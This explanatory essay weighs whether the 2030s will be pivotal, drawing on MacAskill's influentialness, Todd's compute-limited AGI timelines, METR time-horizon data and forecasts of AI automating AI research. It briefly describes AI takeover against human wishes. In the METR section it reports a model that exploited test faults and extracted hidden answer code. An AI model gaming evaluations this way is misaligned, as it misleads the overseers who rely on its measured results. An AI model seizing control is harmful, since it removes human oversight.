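# Whether the 2030s will be a pivotal decade for the long-term future, and the case for gaining capital and influence before then

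## What it means for a decade to be pivotal

Some researchers believe that events in the years around 2030 could shape human civilisation for thousands of years or longer, mainly because AI systems may by then do most of the cognitive work that people do now, including the research that produces better AI. Some of them conclude that anyone who wants the long-term future to go well should gain money, ownership or positions of influence before the change comes. Other people reason similarly out of self-interest. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that many people in Silicon Valley have chosen to build wealth as quickly as they can before their skills become irrelevant. He does not share their premise. It is an open question whether the premise is right, and a separate one what it would justify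 if it were.

The idea that the present is a decisive time owes its modern form to the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, traces it through three of Parfit's statements. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present the hinge of history. He wrote that the world had never changed so fast, that people would soon have even greater powers to transform themselves and their successors, and that if humanity survived this dangerous period, its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he went further, saying that if no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe, which he thought fairly likely, only humans could start a galaxy-wide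 civilisation lasting billions of years, and they could still destroy themselves first. Parfit never defended the claim at length. MacAskill notes that he came closest in the talk, when he remarked that a large asteroid, among other things, could wipe out a species confined to one planet.

Later writers shortened the period. MacAskill's 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, compared centuries. He reported that many longtermists he knew (people who hold that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most) gave the present century a better than 30% chance of being the most influential ever. *Hinge of history*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists Toby Ord among the claim's supporters for his book *The Precipice* (2020), along with Holden Karnofsky, whose 2021 essays argued for a "most important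 century". By 2025, some writers were making the claim about the next few years. Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) called the next five years "unusually crucial". *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, published by 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation Todd co-founded, similarly argues that AI may set off an explosion of new technology before 2030, which would make these years "one of the most pivotal periods in history", and that this is likely enough that people should already plan around it.

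Shortening the period makes the claim much stronger. Suppose that exactly one decade in the next four hundred years will be decisive, and that we have no reason to think any decade is likelier than another. The 2030s then have a one in forty chance of being that decade. Parfit's reasons concern the whole modern era, so the case for the 2030s needs further evidence about that decade.

### Eventful, lasting and open to change

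Someone who calls the 2030s pivotal may mean that a great deal will happen in the decade, that its results will last, or that people can change those results by acting beforehand. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

In an invented country, Maravia, firms hand most office work to AI systems between 2031 and 2040. Output triples, half the workforce changes occupation, the owners of data centres become the country's richest families, and two governments fall. By 2070, however, taxes have broken up the new fortunes, voters have rewritten the constitution twice, and Maravia is much as it would have been if the same systems had arrived twenty years later. The decade was eventful, but its results did not last. A Maravian in 2028 could also have done little to change those results, because foreign companies built the systems and set the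 pace, and neither a household's savings nor a seat in the Maravian parliament had any effect on them.

In a different ending, the ruling party puts AI systems in charge of the army, the police and the vote count in 2038, and nobody manages to remove the party from power for a thousand years. Although the results last, the Maravian of 2028 may still have had no way to prevent them, or no way to know which party to fear.

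With that ending, Maravia's decade is pivotal. A period is pivotal when its events largely determine how the long-term future goes, whether or not anyone alive then could know this or steer events. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. He lives at a pivotal time, but giving him more food, tools or followers would do nothing, in expectation, for the long-term future, because he doesn't know he could use them to influence it.

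The hunter-gatherer's time lacks influentialness, MacAskill's measure of how much expected good a unit of resources does at a given time if someone spends it on direct work rather than investing it. By the definition in his 2019 post, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

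Influentialness depends on what a person could do, so it can be high even when nobody acts. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if she kept quiet. Influentialness also differs from how much happens in a period. According to the 2019 post, more may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have had more effect in the seventeenth because the population was about a fifth as large. Influentialness also varies between people living at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic doesn't have the opportunities open to a rich donor, so MacAskill strictly defines the measure for a person at a particular time. The 2030s could therefore be highly influential for a handful of officials and company directors but hardly influential for most of the people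 who prepare for the decade.

### The time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two worldviews on which a particular period could settle the long-term future. On the first, the time of perils, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the coming period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined species on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some survive by limiting what anyone may do with that power, and the rest perish. On Earth the period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon add to the danger. It ends safely when people become wise enough to manage their technology or have settled enough planets that no single disaster can reach them all.

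This view depends heavily on the risk of extinction falling later. If the risk stays at 10% per century forever, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds a tenth of a century to the expected future. If the risk instead drops to 0.01% per century after this one, the same cut adds about a hundred centuries, a thousand times as much. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows MacAskill's point that permanently high risk removes the grounds for thinking extinction prevention enormously valuable. He adds that people must also be unusually able to reduce the risk, since a danger nobody can lessen has no bearing on what they should do.

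Lock-in is a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as who rules or which values guide it, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. On the value lock-in view, humanity is approaching the invention of a technology that could let the agents alive at that moment maintain their values indefinitely. In the best-known version, which MacAskill associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI system gains the ability to improve its own intelligence, uses each gain to make the next, and within perhaps days or weeks exceeds all of humanity combined. If its goals are its own, the result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. If people control it, whether everyone or a small group, their preferences govern everything that follows. The 2019 post attributes a more general version to the researcher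 Carl Shulman, in which the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

The two views differ considerably in what they imply about a single decade. The time of perils has already lasted eighty years and may go on for centuries, so it singles out the 2030s only if some new danger is concentrated there. Value lock-in would naturally happen over a short period, and it also gives a reason to act before that period begins. MacAskill observes that earlier times could still be very influential if they allowed someone to prevent extinction or to shape the values of the people alive when lock-in happens. The whole lock-in view depends on a separate question, which is how rule or values could persist for so long.

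### Spending now against investing

MacAskill chose his definition of influentialness to settle whether an altruist should spend her money now or invest it for others to spend later. The altruist cares how much good she does but, as Riley Harris's summary of the paper specifies, not when it happens.

The case for investing begins with compound growth. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund multiplies over 200 years by

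1.05^200 ≈ 17,000.

The world will be richer by then too, so its share of the world economy rises much less. If the return is one percentage point above the rate of economic growth, that share multiplies by roughly

1.01^200 ≈ 7.

The relevant number depends on what the money is for. A donor buying something with a fixed real price, such as a course of medicine, gets the full 17,000, while a donor competing with other rich people for company shares or political influence gets closer to 7. In both cases the delay matters little by the altruist's own standard, since two centuries are a tiny part of the future of a civilisation that might last for billions of years. MacAskill also counts time spent winning over others who share one's aims as investing.

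People in the future may also know more than we do. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources, and someone in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0, you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to let them decide.

However, opportunities to do good may be better now than later. MacAskill adopts a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which the expected good done at a given time depends on the amount spent, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and a scale factor for the opportunities at that time, called influentialness. A small donor's spending hardly changes the value of the next pound, so spending today does more good than waiting if the ratio of today's influentialness to the later time's is greater than the factor by which the fund would have grown. If the fund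 would grow 17,000-fold in real terms over 200 years, the present would have to be more than 17,000 times as influential as the 2220s for spending now to do more good.

A decisive decade in the near future would clear that hurdle, impossible as it looks. If the 2030s fix the course of civilisation, money that arrives in the 2220s cannot change it. Influentialness falls towards zero after the decade, and no rate of return makes up for that. Growth before the decade is modest. Ten years at 5% multiply a fund by 1.63, and a return one point above economic growth raises the fund's share of the economy by about a tenth over that time. This argument works only if the decade is near. MacAskill remarks that whether the most influential time is one century away or ten makes little practical difference, because the altruist should save in both cases. He says the argument for saving fails only if our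 own lifetimes are far more influential than later ones. He thinks this quite unlikely, because so special a position has very low prior odds and because knowledge keeps growing.

If the 2030s were more decisive than the 2220s, altruists would have a reason not to save their money for centuries. But that comparison wouldn't settle whether an altruist who expects the crucial moment in 2034 should spend immediately on preparations or hold her money until then.

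### AGI, the transition and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Some writers set a lower bar. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and Todd, in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, described AI that could do almost any job that people can do virtually. A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without knowing which definition the forecaster is using.

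The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it, including AI research. It may come well after AGI, because companies have to release the systems, regulators have to permit them, and employers have to fit them to particular jobs. Astral Codex Ten uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Narayanan also denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On this view, AGI could arrive in 2033 and much of the transition could still happen in the 2040s.

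An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems supply more research labour, which produces better systems. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI close to human level at research, run on the computing power available by the end of this decade, would be equivalent to a 10- to 1,000-fold larger AI research workforce. That alone would give a large one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, a doubling of research effort has to more than double algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI systems achieve with a given amount of computing. 80,000 Hours says only that this may have been true historically, though the argument depends heavily on it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster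 gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, thinks the term "intelligence explosion" is misleading. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did grow dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and those changes may have mattered as much. He expects AI to produce explosive economic growth, but through many sectors changing together. Early investors and officials would then have no single laboratory breakthrough to prepare for.

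## The case that the years around 2030 are decisive

Benjamin Todd focuses on the years around 2030 because AI companies can keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the present rate only until some point between 2028 and 2032. He argues that AI improves fastest while these resources grow fastest. By the time their growth slows, either AI will be doing enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress will slow too. He first made the argument in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.

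The argument is about when powerful AI will arrive and does not address whether its effects would last. Unlike Parfit's remarks, though, it gives a reason to expect one decade to matter more than those just before and after it.

### Inputs that cannot keep tripling

The total computing power (compute) available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year. Training compute has grown even faster, by more than fourfold a year, because companies have also given training a larger share of the total. Each year researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with about a third as much compute as the year before. Together, the growth in training compute and these efficiency gains raise "effective" compute about twelvefold a year.

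Companies have used this compute to train larger models and to let models think for longer. They also use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the company adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. In addition, they have given models the tools and memory to carry out long tasks. Todd expects all of these methods to keep working until at least 2028. However, reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to most of it now, so the compute spent on it can now grow only as fast as the total.

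Companies are now building data centres that, by 2028, could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars. Todd thinks companies could afford this if AI earned trillions, and he is more worried about the supply of chips.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the leading AI chips. Until recently, most of its advanced production went into mobile phones, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking a larger share. They now take about half. Once that share has doubled, further growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, can make. Todd thinks it possible that ASML at full stretch could support only 20% more chips a year from 2029 onwards. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute grows annually by a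 factor of

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56,

or roughly 50% a year. The effect on the calendar is large. The time needed for a further hundredfold increase in compute is

years = ln 100 / ln (annual growth factor),

which gives 4.2 years at threefold growth and 11.4 years at 1.5-fold growth. Companies that began at the start of 2028 would finish in early 2032 at the faster rate and in the middle of 2039 at the slower one.

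Electricity may run short at about the same time. At current sales, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase by 2030 would use 40% or more. The United States could build enough power plants, but construction takes time, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it.

The supply of researchers is harder to measure. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing workforce. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would employ 300,000 people by 2033. Many OpenAI employees do no research, so headcount is only a rough measure, but no talent pool can support such growth for long. Todd expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and then more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can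 replace researchers by then.

The two shortages also reinforce each other, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. Todd estimates that slower compute growth alone would make two years of progress take three to five years. If workforce growth also slowed dramatically, the same progress might take five to seven years.

### Why the odds peak

Todd's argument implies that the yearly chance of reaching AGI rises and then falls, whereas people who don't know when AGI will arrive often assume that it is about equally likely in any given year. Suppose nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, and each tenfold increase has a 20% chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so the chance of reaching AGI is about 10% a year. If growth slows to 50% a year, a tenfold increase takes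 nearly six years, and the yearly chance falls to about 4%.

The 20% figure is invented, but the chance of reaching the threshold would rise and fall in the same way with a different figure. In the decades when companies increased compute slowly, they tried few new scales and had little chance of reaching the threshold. They now move through new scales quickly, but after about 2030 they will probably slow down again. Algorithmic progress should slow at about the same time, which would make the chance fall more steeply.

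The shape of the probability curve depends on whether AGI comes from growing inputs. If it instead requires an idea that some small group could have in any year, the curve should be flatter. Current systems cannot learn much from a few examples or keep learning once in use, and fixing those weaknesses might take such an idea. Todd replies that new sources of progress have appeared every year or two, and more fundamental advances about once a decade, because researchers look for a new method whenever progress from an old one slows. He expects them to keep succeeding as long as compute and talent keep growing. That pattern makes any such idea more likely to arrive while the inputs are growing, although the record is short.

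Todd divides the future into three scenarios. In the fast scenario, AI capable of transforming the economy or science arrives within the next few years. In the medium one, progress begins to slow around 2029, but companies are close enough by then to build such AI before 2036. In the long one, AI becomes much better at clearly defined tasks but cannot do the open-ended work that would change the pace of science or growth, and life looks fairly normal for decades. He gives the fast scenario a 40% chance, the medium one 30%, and everything else, including the long one, 30%.

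He warns that each figure can "easily move around by 25 percentage points depending on the day", so his probability for the fast scenario could be 15% or 65%. His figures also assume that there is no major pause, and by late 2026 a pause was a serious proposal. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while President Trump and the head of the chip designer Nvidia opposed it. His figures support giving the years up to 2036 much more weight than they would get if every year in the coming centuries counted equally, but they are too imprecise to show that 2031, say, matters more than 2034.

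### Task horizons and revenue

Whether AI will be able to sustain its own progress by 2030 depends partly on how quickly it is improving now. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the time human experts need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates both by running models on more than a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve to the results.

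The 50% horizon was a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and a few minutes for GPT-4. It doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond what METR's original set of tasks could measure. But at 80% reliability, they managed only tasks of about three hours. Small error rates accumulate over the many steps of a long task. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from about 12% to about 82%.

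Todd extrapolates the stricter measure. A month of human work is about 167 hours, or 56 times the present three-hour horizon, which is nearly six doublings. At four months per doubling, models would manage month-long tasks in the second half of 2028 and year-long tasks about fifteen months later. Todd suggests that a model capable of month-long tasks might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and a company could run millions of copies.

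The measurement becomes unreliable at the lengths that matter for this forecast. METR's estimates were already imprecise before its tasks ran out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, as 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up, in one case extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon METR estimated for the model depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

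METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. The upward trend is well supported, but the forecast of month-long tasks in 2028 extends it far beyond the range METR has tested well.

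The trend would also bend if compute growth slowed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model horizons as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments. Since horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

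If compute growth falls by half, so does horizon growth. On Todd's figures, slowing compute growth from threefold to 1.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about eleven. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues find that models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Their direct test covered only two families of models, and they do not regard it as decisive. They also assume, but do not show, that AI cannot sustain its own progress by using its labour in place of extra compute.

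Todd also uses revenue to measure AI progress, because companies cannot raise it by training a model to pass a test. Leading AI companies' revenue is now about $100 billion a year. By his figures, it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2026 rate, it would reach $10 trillion a year in a little over two and a half years. If it grew threefold a year, it would take a little over four years. Todd thinks systems earning that much would be close to AGI, in the sense of AI that can do most remote work.

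That sum is just under a tenth of world output, so this extrapolation also runs a hundredfold beyond anything yet observed. Despite high spending on AI, most firms have yet to see a visible effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Revenue shows that some customers find AI very valuable, but the survey suggests they are still a minority.

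### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems. It adds that no system can yet design its successor alone, and that this outcome is not inevitable. According to company figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, a new Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

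These figures show heavy use, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. To estimate this effect, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined benchmark score. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

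Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. With public models alone, one could read the data as a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading because they continue the steeper line. A real acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but a doubling is only the middle of a wide range of estimates.

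An acceleration of this kind may still depend on ever more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if those inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They express the strength of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion as a product of three factors. The loop sustains acceleration if

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

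They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

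The only evidence on that last quantity is rough. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If they were right, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

At that rate, a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency raises capability enough to multiply research effort by only about 1.75, so each round of the loop yields a smaller gain than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and a lower one would weaken the loop further.

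The finding is compatible with METR's. While Anthropic's compute and staff are still growing, even a weak loop amplifies the effect of that growth, so progress could double in speed. The weakness would become apparent only when growth in compute and staff slowed, because progress would then slow too. Todd's argument therefore depends on whether the loop passes the 15% threshold before chips and researchers run short, which can't be determined from today's pace of progress.

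The loop appears to be getting stronger. Over the same 16 points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 9.4. Some Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model now report a twelvefold gain. This doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because their model is stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research effort also rises less than individual productivity, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. But the comparison shows that the September estimate could quickly go out of date. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

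The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI tools now make programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that if the trend continues, the multiple would reach twenty in 2028. Its modelling suggests that this would noticeably accelerate progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues, by contrast, that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more of their work is wasted or repeated, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. METR's report of no significant bottleneck counts against this for the coming year, but gives little information about 2030.

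### Whether money could remove the limits

The claim that compute growth must fall after 2028 depends on the assumption that companies cannot pay for more chips and electricity. Todd himself doubts this assumption. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the present price for it. TSMC has invested only about $30 billion a year over the last five years. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion, a tenth of it would be more than three times that annual investment.

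AI revenue would pass $1 trillion in early 2028 if it kept growing at its 2026 rate, or in late 2028 if it tripled each year. New chip factories and power plants take years to build, and ASML would first have to expand its production of lithography machines. Money that arrives in 2028 would therefore add little compute before the early 2030s, unless investors paid for the expansion in advance.

They may do so, since outside investment already finances most of what AI companies spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note. This dependence could also bring the slowdown forward, because investors could cut back after a disappointing year, before any factory reached its limit. Some obstacles are political, such as the local opposition that led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

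Todd's 1.5-fold figure is probably too low if AI revenue keeps growing as it has, because he derives it from what ASML could supply, and that revenue would pay for more machines. But the hump in probability would remain even if compute growth slowed less sharply. If compute doubled every year, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years, still much longer than the 4.2 years it takes now. The period of high probability would last further into the 2030s and end more gradually.

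### Tidy tasks and messy work

The trends in task horizons and AI research come mostly from work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Todd thinks the best case against rapid progress is that AI will become superhuman at such tasks and remain poor at long, ill-defined ones that require a lot of context. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and nobody can quickly tell whether a business strategy or a new line of research was right. Most professional jobs contain a great deal of this work. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job becomes only

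1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

times faster.

The evidence from demanding professional work mostly weakens Todd's case. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI agents in eleven valuable fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Each task had an eight-hour limit, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some scores by making leading models refuse work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but they can't explain the result in law. One round of scores also can't show a trend. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, mastered the hardest set of problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath little more than a year after its release, so low scores can rise quickly, at least where answers are easy to check.

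In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and employees may give AI different tasks as it improves. But the data come from actual work, and they suggest that the gap between benchmark results and real research is widening.

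On the other side, Todd cites METR's finding that models improved at similar rates on the messier tasks in its collection, although from a lower starting point. Judging whether a plan is good is also easier than thinking of one, so companies can use AI to grade AI's answers and train on the results. However, METR's latest tests included the kind of judgement that AI research requires. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

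If AI failed at messy work, the research loop would be weaker, because AI research is partly messy. AI can already help make training code run faster, a task where a computer can measure the gain. But if the code running on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Further progress then depends on people choosing new directions, and the acceleration that looked self-sustaining turns out to be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and similar fields is more likely in the near term than one that covers most of the economy. They add that it might spread if a narrow system made a discovery such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

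A narrow acceleration could still make the years around 2030 dangerous, although it would leave most professional work to people for longer. AI agents have already broken into real companies, and Todd points out that a single invention, such as nuclear weapons, can change the course of history. Trends in tidy tasks are enough to support a forecast of AI-enabled cyberattacks by 2030. The case for saving because AI will replace most workers by then also depends on those trends carrying over to the messy work that makes up most jobs, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

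## The case that the decisive years come earlier, later or spread over decades

On Todd's argument, AGI is most likely to arrive in the years just before and after 2030. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, in which case people in the 2030s would be living with decisions already made. Others think AGI is decades away because it needs advances that more chips won't bring. Others expect capable AI fairly soon, but think firms and governments will adopt it so slowly that no single decade will be decisive.

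### An intelligence explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. An intelligence explosion follows, and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

The group later moved its dates back, then moved them sharply forward in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter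 standard than AGI. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The biggest single influence on them was METR's report on Anthropic. If the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, which would also be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI has to make researchers considerably more than 1.7 times as productive, because some progress comes from extra computing power, which AI assistants don't supply.

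Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several measures to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. If AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The date moves later if those futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

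The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on data from one company. The anchor is also uncertain. With the lower figure of 1.4 that Lorica cites, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. That is roughly in line with the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected for the year, according to thezvi. In a recent survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute defined rapid acceleration as a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress, and even the higher estimate falls short of that.

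*Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Its author would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The post also distinguishes the date when AI takes over research from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Humanity could pass that point before most people notice any change in their own jobs. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

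If the forecasters are right, a doctorate finished in 2031 or an election won in 2032 comes too late to affect the outcome. Someone who wants to influence it would have to use the skills, money and contacts she already has. The forecasters call for a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement.

### Twenty years or more to AGI

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025), Tamay Besiroglu's co-founder, put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, around 2045. He noted that most people would still call this aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain. Erdil thinks trends in revenue, technology and computing power don't reliably lead to full automation within ten years. He also doubts that AI labour could set off explosive progress in software alone.

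His doubt about a software explosion has held up better than the other part of his case. Cunningham and colleagues found that the research loop is still too weak to sustain itself. But by Todd's figures, leading AI companies' revenue has grown about tenfold since April 2025, which weakens any argument based on how little AI earned then.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in a September 2026 interview with the French magazine *Alliancy* that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that an intelligent system must learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan its actions, and that it cannot learn to do this by predicting text. If he is right, another hundredfold increase in compute might produce models that are much better at programming, but not AGI. However, this does not establish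 when AGI would arrive, because a language model that was very good at programming and mathematics could help people find the missing method, and AGI might follow soon after.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum. He has argued that reinforcement learning brought gains for little extra compute only while it used a small part of companies' total, which is no longer the case. Todd reasons similarly but expects the slowdown a year or more later. A one-year difference matters a great deal if AI is close to sustaining its own progress. METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, which is evidence against an early slowdown but not against one in 2028.

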